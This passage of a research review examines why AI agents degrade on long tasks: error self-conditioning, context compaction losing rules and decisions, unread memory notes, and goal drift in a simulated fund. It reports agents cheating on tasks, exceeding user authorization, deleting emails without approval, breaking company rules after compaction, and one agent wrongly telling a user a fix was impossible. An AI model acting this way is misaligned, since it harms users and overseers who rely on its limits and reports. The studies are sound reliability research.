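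Even after a perfect history, accuracy at step 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, an effect of length alone. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a clean history but still got worse after one full of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning during training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after many mistakes is another mistake.

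Earlier errors did not have the same effect on reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before answering. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at step 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to complete the task correctly instead of producing a likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason is that the models saw only their earlier answers, without the reasoning behind them, and so worked out each step afresh; their reasoning did not refer back to earlier steps. Working this way is fine for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but an agent debugging a program has to take into account what it has already tried.

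Later experiments confirm the effect and cast doubt on how far reasoning removes it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports an experiment that changed whether earlier statements in a model's long answer were correct. Later statements were less accurate when earlier ones were wrong. The correctness of the whole answer so far had roughly twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten statements, so a recent run of correct statements may not make up for early errors. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew longer, even when earlier correctness was held constant.

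Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong draft solutions, and told the models to check the drafts before writing their own solutions. With one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. GPT-5 barely changed on the same problems, but fell from 88% to 82% on problems from the 2025 competition, where Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94% to 90%. The open models still did worse when they were told the draft was wrong. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch.

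These results need not contradict those of Sinha and colleagues. An old error in a running total does not affect how to look up the next word, but a model retrying a proof can easily start from its failed attempt. An agent on its third try at fixing a bug is in the same position as the model retrying a proof. Size and training evidently help, since the frontier models lost much less than the small ones, although Cheng and colleagues tested the frontier models only on competition mathematics.

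*Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports that earlier mistakes can lead models to abandon answers they would otherwise give confidently. On a set of spatial reasoning problems, accuracy without errors in the context correlated only moderately with accuracy after two wrong answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52), and hardly at all for GPT-4.1 (0.13). A weak correlation means that the mistakes affected some problems much more than others, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy fell on average.

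Different operations also get worse at different rates. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to update a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. But the chance of an error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

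Most of that rise came from the task, because later steps included codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which the model often missed. The model did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It did begin to report new codes as duplicates, and it made 39 of these false alarms after step 200, compared with one before.

Serval then added 10 to the counter in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value, adding one correctly each time. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right value within two steps. This problem differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. The one false value in its history made every later total wrong.

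### Rising risk within a run, falling risk across tasks

These experiments seem to conflict with Hamilton's falling hazard, but both can be right. Imagine 100 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, each with three stages. The risk rises from stage to stage in both groups:

| Stage | Risk on easy tasks | Risk on hard tasks | Share of all remaining runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 40% |
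| 2 | 2% | 90% | 17% |
| 3 | 4% | 95% | 6% |

In the first stage, 40 of the runs on hard tasks fail. About 60 runs survive, and only 10 of those are on hard tasks. By the third stage, only one run on a hard task remains. The combined hazard falls because the runs most likely to fail have already ended, even though each surviving run is now more likely to fail than it was before.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two effects. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for an agent, and half of single runs succeeded, two runs would both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, both runs would succeed half the time. Zhao uses how often both runs succeed to estimate k within tasks. Two runs carry twice the accumulated risk of one, so the chance that both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that a single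 run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. That task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, but only about 1.4 times as long if k = 2, because risk then builds up faster.

The method gives no sign of a falling hazard in METR's data. For the original tasks, Zhao's estimates of k are above 1 for all five of the most capable models, even when they come only from pairs of runs that METR launched at different times, which would mean a rising hazard. The evidence from the newer tasks is weaker. The same test worked for only five of the ten leading models, and three of those five had a k clearly above 1. With only the tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten had a k clearly above 1.

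Even this calculation assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be checked with METR's data. Zhao tested an equivalent assumption on chains of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning turned on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

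The steps were identical, so being part of a longer task had made them harder. In a repeat of the experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task was extended to 96. The largest part of the effect on both models came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to about that of the short version.

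Both models are small, and neither had tools or a real job to do. Still, the experiment means that a steep decline across METR's tasks need not come from errors accumulating during a run. An agent may do worse from the start of a long task because it has more instructions to read. Benchmark designers could test which explanation holds for real work by building tasks that share their first part and recording whether each run is still correct when that part ends, as Zhao recommends. Until they do, the step-by-step experiments provide much better evidence that agents can get worse as they go than the fitted curves do, though this evidence comes mostly from small models on artificial tasks.

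### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Researchers can also repeat a task many times and ask whether the agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance measures how far the answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if every failure is the same and 1 if the failures have nothing in common.

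On a software task, for example, Hägele and colleagues record which of the program's tests each attempt passes. For a test that an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The score is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. An agent that never passes the test scores 0, and one that passes it 90% of the time scores 0.9. An agent that nearly always passes gets a high score because its few failures differ from its usual result, so a high score doesn't imply a bad agent.

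Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency between attempts. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were still more inconsistent, though about as accurate. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong in some unusual way.

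The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error.

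The implications for advanced AI are disputed. In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues write that failures on harder tasks become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that this shifts from a technical definition of incoherence to the everyday one. Under the technical definition, a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as almost wholly incoherent, even though it would succeed at nearly everything, including pursuing a harmful goal. The same definition would make a rock perfectly coherent. The critic also thinks the evidence on model size leans the other way, but accepts that the researchers could fairly have reported a link between incoherence and task length.

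A reply from the researchers' side conceded much of this, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion even if one accepts the definition. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that one number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

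The objection to the name is right, and it matters here because coherence on a long task is a property of a single run. An agent could follow a sensible plan from start to finish in each of two runs and still get a high error-incoherence score, if the plans were different and failed in different ways. Another agent could forget the same requirement at the same point in every run and score zero. *The Hot Mess of AI* is therefore better evidence that long runs are unpredictable than that agents become less coherent during them.

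### How often people make mistakes

People's errors accumulate too. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, Raymond Panko reviewed years of experiments and audits and found that people typically make errors in a few percent of cells. In a 1998 experiment by Panko and Ralph Sprague, students built a simple spreadsheet to price the construction of a wall. About 2% of the cells were wrong, but about a third of the spreadsheets contained an error. At a 2% error rate per cell, a sheet with 100 independent formulas would have no errors 13% of the time.

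Panko's figures cannot be compared directly with the ledger result, where a small model made errors in copying and adding on fewer than 0.5% of steps, because writing a formula is harder than copying a code. His figures also count the errors left in finished work, after people have had a chance to fix some of them, so people must make errors at a higher rate while working. The figures do show that people do not manage long tasks by making almost no mistakes along the way.

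Sinha and colleagues say that people usually improve with practice, whereas the models got worse, but they did not test people on the task. The classic evidence on practice is mainly about speed. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1981 that as people practice many kinds of task, the time they need falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Fatigue and boredom work against improvement. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. A person's error rate can therefore rise or fall over a working day, depending on how much they have left to learn and how monotonous the work is.

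People can also be slow to abandon a wrong idea. Cheng and colleagues compare contextual drag to anchoring, the tendency of a number or suggestion to influence someone's judgment even after it has been discredited. They tested only models, so their results don't show whether people would be better at ignoring the same wrong drafts.

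## Keeping track of the state of the work

Suppose an agent does the purchasing for a small office. On Monday it checks a courier's website and finds that an order of chairs has not arrived. It then deals with several hundred unrelated messages. On Thursday the supplier's invoice comes in, and the agent should hold back the payment until the chairs turn up. The agent can lose or corrupt the fact at several points along the way:

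| What has to happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent notices the fact | It never opens the courier's page, or misses the line |
| The fact stays usable in the context window | The text is still there, but the model overlooks it |
| The fact survives trimming or compaction | The summary mentions the order but not the missing delivery |
| Its status stays correct | The summary treats an open problem as settled |
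| The agent saves a note and reads it later | It never opens the file |
| The note stays current | The chairs arrive on Wednesday, and nobody changes the note |
| The agent acts at the right moment | It has read the note, but pays the invoice anyway |

### Overlooking facts in a long context

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested how agents cope as the material around a task grows. In one task, the agent collects the dates of final exams from a course website and from emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the material the agent needs to read ranges from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The test has 15 tasks with five versions at each size, and a program checks the finished work. Success fell steeply:

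| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 96,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 45% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 44% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 16% | 7% |

The agents never read some of the facts they missed. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls, even though there was more and more to read. Zeng and colleagues also saw agents forget earlier instructions and slightly alter details they had read. But part of the decline may have little to do with memory, because a larger course website can have more exams to list, and a single wrong entry fails the task. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where agents make repairs that depend on one another, success fell as the number of repairs grew, even among runs with similar context lengths. Backlund and Petersson likewise found that breakdowns in Vending-Bench did not coincide with the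 context window filling up.

Those models date from 2025, and retrieval from long texts has since improved a great deal. One test asks a model to find a particular one of eight similar items in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding an item on request is easier than the purchasing agent's job. Nobody asks that agent about the chairs on Thursday, so it has to realize for itself that the invoice makes Monday's delivery relevant.

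### What trimming and compaction remove

The simplest way to free space is trimming, in which the harness deletes the oldest text or old tool outputs. This removes old facts, even important ones. A compaction summary can keep important facts, but the model has to choose them before it is clear which ones later work will require. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so a model with only the summary cannot determine which one happened. For example, if the only record of Monday's work is "ordered six chairs", the model cannot determine whether the chairs arrived.

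Agents can lose isolated facts when their context is compacted. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude had 2,000 facts about drugs in its context, and compaction shrank them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. Asked about 20 of them, Claude got eight right and reported the other 12 as lost. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) gave an agent ten invented facts, such as the code for a build freeze, and deleted the file they came from. The agent, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then audited source code through 108 compactions. The facts disappeared at the first compaction and were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. By the end, the agent was searching the harness's session files on disk to reconstruct them.

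Compaction does much less damage to whole projects. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild programs from scratch and train small models. They triggered compaction at points ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The trigger point made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early compaction on one of the three kinds of project, reproducing papers, where it scored 0.38 at the lowest trigger point and about 0.60 once the trigger point reached 260,000 tokens.

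Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files. An agent that forgets how far it has got with a program can check the program itself, but no file contains the rules it was given. The program-building task stated its three rules against cheating only once, at the start. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness's instructions were to include lasting constraints. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. These omissions don't explain why agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary.

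The same pattern appeared in 44 coding sessions with real users, who had given a total of 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 19% of these instructions, including 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. By contrast, models seem to follow prohibitions easily while they are still in context. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had a problem to solve, but followed instructions to avoid something almost as often as before. Summaries presumably omit prohibitions because the work can continue without them.

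### When a rule disappears

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In one scenario, company policy forbids emails to outside addresses, and the agent is later asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen tested seven models on nine such rules, three times each. The models never broke a rule while it was still in their context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Models that had never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs, so compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

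The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't, though these figures also include runs in which Chen planted text to push the rule out. In a more direct test, Chen edited the summary of one model, GLM-5.1, by hand. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. A long history without compaction caused no violations either, so the missing rule was the cause, not the length of the text.

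Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4. Summarizing led agents to break ordinary company policies far more than safety norms such as protecting customers' personal data, which models mostly follow without being told. The 30% figure is not a good estimate for everyday use, because Chen deliberately forced the summaries to be very short. With a 300-word limit, the summaries kept 88% of the rules and agents broke the rules in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, the summaries kept 23% and agents broke the rules in 28% of runs.

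Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found the same failure in an agent that was suggesting emails to delete. The user had told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so some of the deletions had another cause.

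In their wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. They mostly used smaller models in the wider tests and built some of the histories by joining unrelated conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. Both research groups also tried keeping the rules in a separate list and adding it back after every compaction. This raised retention above 90% in Wang and colleagues' main tests. In Chen's tests, it reduced passive violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

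### Keeping the facts but losing the place

An agent can also lose track of its work when every fact remains available. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps that an agent can query again at any time. At 590 points where compaction occurred, they restored the same state of the apps and let the agent continue with either the recent history intact or the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to be rejected by the apps. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of what it had already done.

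At moderate limits, plain trimming did as well as summaries or slightly better, even though it discarded most of the history. Summaries did better only at the tightest limit, by 73% to 42%. Min and colleagues think that agents use the exact sequence of recent actions and results to track where they are in the work, and that a summary replaces this sequence with a general account of progress. They could not fully separate this effect from that of summaries omitting or distorting information.

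Decisions are especially easy to lose, because an agent may never write them down outside its own reasoning. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a case from an ordinary coding session. The user wanted to know why text copied from a terminal came with stray line breaks, and to have one case fixed. The agent worked out how to fix that case, but its context was compacted before it built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

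Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods. They also ran it 15 times without compaction, and the agent kept to its decision every time. With the harness's ordinary summary, it did so much less often, partly because the model writing the summary could not see the agent's reasoning. The researchers' own method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible remarks word for word, shortens each tool call to a brief signature, and drops the tools' outputs and the agent's reasoning, which the agent can look up later. Agents kept to the decision about twice as often with this method as with either of the others. They still did so significantly more often when the researchers blocked access to the old reasoning, evidently because the remarks and actions that followed the decision preserved part of it. This is a single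 case, and the researchers were testing their own software, but few other experiments follow one decision so closely.

### Notes that nobody reads

Agents can also keep records outside the context window. Whether a record helps depends partly on how it gets back into the context. *Memorix* (2026) describes how harnesses load certain instruction files in full before the agent starts, while an ordinary workspace file has no effect until the agent opens it. OpenClaw, a popular harness, has both kinds of memory. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it automatically loads a file of long-term facts and preferences in private sessions, but the agent opens its daily logs itself, following an instruction. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save lasting notes shortly before compaction.

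Agents often don't read their stored notes unless something prompts them to. Saha stored four notes relevant to a programming task, connected the tools for reading them and included guidance on using them, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. In two other runs, the harness put an index of the notes into the context at the start, and the agents began consulting the notes almost immediately. The samples are tiny, and every run passed its tests, so leaving the notes unread wasted at most some time and money. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), reflections on their own experience made up 22% of the records that game-playing agents stored, but only about 1% of what they read back.

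Saving the complete history doesn't solve this problem. Salle and colleagues wrote it to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model clearly did better than with a summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A database of separate facts is easier to search, and the one in *Facts as First Class Objects* returned all 20 drug facts. But the experimenters asked for those facts, and an agent that has forgotten something has no reason to search for it.

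A progress file, which an agent leaves in one session for the next, can omit information needed in the next one. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) gives the example of an agent building a plumber's website. A preview on a narrow screen shows that some boxes overflow. The website's files contain the current code, but they don't record which preview exposed the fault or whether anyone has checked the repair. If the progress file omits this too, the agent may rely on an untested fix in the next session.

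Notes also go out of date. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can replace an older note with a new one, and Saha's system adds a warning if a file has changed since the agent made a note about it. LongHorizon-Harness audits its records of the task state.

A promising compromise is to give agents short summaries of their past work and let them look up the full record when needed. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), agents with this kind of record repeatedly tried to improve a solution, and the harness summarized the strategy and result of each attempt. Compared with ordinary compaction, this worked no better during the first tenth of the run, but later the agents found improvements about 24% more often.

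OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement with GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its coding agent. Astra can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for details the notes left out, though it must first detect that something is missing. OpenAI says it made the change because each compression can lose details of why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The feature was experimental at launch, and the announcement includes no measurement of its effect on long jobs.

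### Remembering to act

Even a current note in plain view helps only if the agent acts on it in time. Psychologists call this prospective memory: remembering to do something later, when a certain time comes or a certain thing happens. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test called Virtual Week for agents. Over seven simulated days and 80 steps, an agent carries on with everyday activities while it decides whether any of 81 delayed tasks is due. Some tasks get canceled or moved, and others depend on information, such as an email, that the agent sees only if it checks. The score penalizes missed and mistimed actions equally:

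F1 = 2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + false alarms + missed actions)

For example, an agent with 50 correct actions, 20 false alarms and 31 misses would score 66%. The best of eight setups, which let the agent turn on a regular reminder to check for news, scored 65.1%. The setup in which the agent kept a to-do list scored 62.8%, with the fewest false alarms of the competitive setups. Agents did worst on tasks that required them to check something other than the clock. With the best setup for these tasks, a reminder every 30 minutes, they got only 15.8% right. Tracking the missing chairs is a task of this kind, since the agent has to go back to the courier's site to find out whether they have come. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.4, so newer models may well do better.

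### Learning carried from one task to the next

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents get better at their work when they keep their notes and files. Five agents worked through nine series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic and electricity use, usually with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started fresh each time.

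Qin and colleagues scored both the final solution and the speed of the search. The search score is the best result found so far, averaged over the whole time allowed. Suppose two agents both finish with a score of 80, but one goes from 0 to 80 after 6 of the 30 minutes and the other after 15. Their search scores are 64 and 40.

Keeping state raised the average search score of all five agents. The gains ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. Agents that kept their state led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by 1.2 points at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions, scoring 7.6 points higher. The other four agents' final scores changed by less than one point in either direction.

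Most of the advantage came early in each problem. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its state, and Sonnet 4.6 reached its first 8.6 minutes sooner. After Qin and colleagues controlled for the timing and quality of the first solution, keeping state did not make any agent improve faster from that point. Agents would get much of this benefit from having working code to adapt, even if they understood the problems no better.

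Qin and colleagues tested whether the lessons themselves helped by resetting the agents but giving them cards with written lessons from earlier problems. Some agents got cards from related problems and others got cards from an unrelated series. For three of the four models, the related cards improved the first solution but slowed the search. They did not reliably improve the final result for any model. Sometimes an agent applied an old lesson too strongly, and one set of very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to settle on a weaker kind of model.

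So what these agents learned on the job mainly helped them get started faster. That is useful when time is short, and the classic evidence on human practice is also mainly about speed. But the series were brief, and most comparisons use only one pair of runs. No people took part, so the study cannot show whether a researcher would have learned more in the same few hours.

### How people return to suspended work

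The standard account of how people remember an unfinished goal comes from Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's *Memory for Goals* (2002). They treat a goal like any other memory. It has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs what a person does next. Activation depends on the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, n, and on its age, T:

activation = ln(n / √T)

If someone suspends a goal and doesn't think of it again until it is four times as old, its activation falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, while newer goals compete with it. To resume the goal, the person usually needs a cue that raises its activation again, such as a half-written email on the screen. The model therefore predicts that people will resume more easily if they have a moment before the interruption to connect the goal with something they will see when they come back. In later experiments by Trafton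 and colleagues, people who got a few seconds' warning resumed faster.

Even very short interruptions make people lose their place. In 2014, Altmann, Trafton and Zachary Hambrick had people repeat a fixed sequence of small steps and occasionally interrupted them. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and those of about four and a half seconds tripled it. The interruptions did not increase mistakes within the steps themselves. Similarly, the agents in AppWorld could still use the apps after a compaction but repeated actions.

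Outside the laboratory, resuming can take much longer. *Omo* (2026), a paper on helping people return to work they have delegated to agents, cites a study of 10,000 recorded programming sessions. The programmers rarely began editing again within a minute, and usually searched through the code first to recover the context. In another study it cites, interrupted people kept up by working faster, but with more stress and effort.

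Writing things down helps people for some of the same reasons that it helps agents. Saha reviews psychological research which found that saving one item outside the head improves memory for the next, and that people tend to remember where they put information instead of the information itself. People also fail to consult their notes and forget to act on them. Liu and Gabriel note that researchers have linked forgotten cockpit actions to a substantial share of major airline accidents, even though pilots rely heavily on checklists.

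A person's memory of a suspended goal fades over a weekend, but an agent's context stays the same word for word. Additional text and the compaction that follows can make the agent lose track of its work, as can an interruption that diverts it to something else. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), five voice agents had instructions to continue reporting their results after the user interrupted. They did so 74% of the time after a simple pause, but only 49% of the time after the user had asked a question.

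No published experiment appears to have given agents and people the same long task with the same interruptions and notes. The closest comparison is *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), which tests models on ten memory tasks from research on people. By default, the models recalled the material almost perfectly, unlike the human participants. But the material fit easily in the context window, where agents remember best. The shop study gave agents and people the same year of work, but its totals reflect both memory and commercial skill.

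## Holding on to the assigned goal

An agent can keep an accurate record of its work and still gradually move away from its assigned goal during a run, without being told to change it. This is called goal drift. Researchers can't observe an agent's goal directly, so they compare its actions in a neutral baseline run with its actions in a run where the surroundings favor a competing goal. The difference is the measured drift. Poor choices that appear in both runs may reflect a lack of skill, but they don't count as drift.

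### Other reasons for leaving the goal

Suppose a fund tells an agent to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and the agent later buys shares in an oil company. The purchase is goal drift only if the agent has the right instruction and the right figures but acts on something else, such as investors' complaints about low returns. If the fund has changed its instructions, the agent is following them. If the agent is relying on an outdated emissions figure, it still has the right goal but is wrong about the state of the task. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for acting on an old or incomplete version of a fact when the current version is in the context.

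Other agents aim for a high score from the start instead of trying to do the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that cheats can act consistently throughout a task while pursuing the wrong goal.

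Some researchers use "drift" for behavior that may not be gradual. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that do more than their users authorized. Three models overstepped in more than half of their runs. On tasks where one of these models overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs on average. Such regular failures look more like a stable tendency than a gradual loss of the goal.

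### A simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. In the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, they told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize emissions. Each step covered one quarter of a year, in which the agent received new prices and a budget, read the news and its email, and bought or sold stocks. Every stock was either profitable with high emissions or unprofitable with low emissions, so each purchase could serve only one goal.

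In one test, the agent spent 30 quarters under pressure to adopt the other goal. It read about successful competitors, received emails from unhappy stakeholders and had to deal with unrelated technical questions. Once it gave in, it saw articles praising the fund's new direction. None of these messages directly instructed it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues scored its purchases like this:

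drift through actions = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal, with b marking the baseline run and e the run under pressure. If the share was 80% in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero, and the maximum is 1.

A second test required the agent to set aside its main goal, minimizing emissions, and maximize profits until the firm managed $5 billion in assets. The agent had to look up the total itself to know when the firm had reached the target. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the agent then had ten quarters to return to its main goal and sell its high-emission stocks. A second score, drift through inaction, measured how much high-emission stock it still held at the end. An agent with 60% of its portfolio in these stocks, compared with 5% in the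 baseline run, would score 0.55 even if all its new purchases were correct.

The four models date from 2024 and are now outdated. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Drift nearly disappeared in this test when the prompt included a few more sentences that called the assigned goal, profit or low emissions, the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other.

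The same emphasis wasn't enough when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters, and every other model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually did too. Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. Arike and colleagues describe its adherence as nearly perfect over more than 100,000 tokens, which is true of its purchases. But after the longest temporary phase, with pressure added, its score for inaction was 0.72, so most of its holdings were still stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

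### Length or imitation

Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase, but the number of tokens was probably not the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's history with an equally long run of a single repeated token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the portfolio but emptied the context, drift no longer increased with the length of the temporary phase. The agents seem to have continued the pattern of their past purchases, much as self-conditioning leads models to repeat errors.

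Another experiment on imitation is less convincing. Arike and colleagues filled the history with meaningless replies, and agents' drift scores rose as they saw more of them. But an agent that copies nonsense can't buy anything, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal. Most correlations between this experiment's results and the original ones were also not statistically significant.

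GPT-4o mini drifted slightly less when it continued runs begun by Sonnet, while Sonnet began to make some wrong purchases when it continued runs begun by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences weren't significant either, but later researchers found much larger ones.

Arike and colleagues advised against using the simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for the best model. In an earlier version of the paper, *Technical Report* (2025), they also warned that they had tested only one environment.

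### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with five newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the last two both with and without reasoning. They also changed the score so that it described the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

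An agent with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3, and it can get back to zero by correcting its mistakes. Unlike the earlier score, this one doesn't subtract a baseline, so it also includes errors caused by lack of skill.

Under direct pressure, all five models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again. Menon and colleagues then asked the newer models to continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifted runs for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

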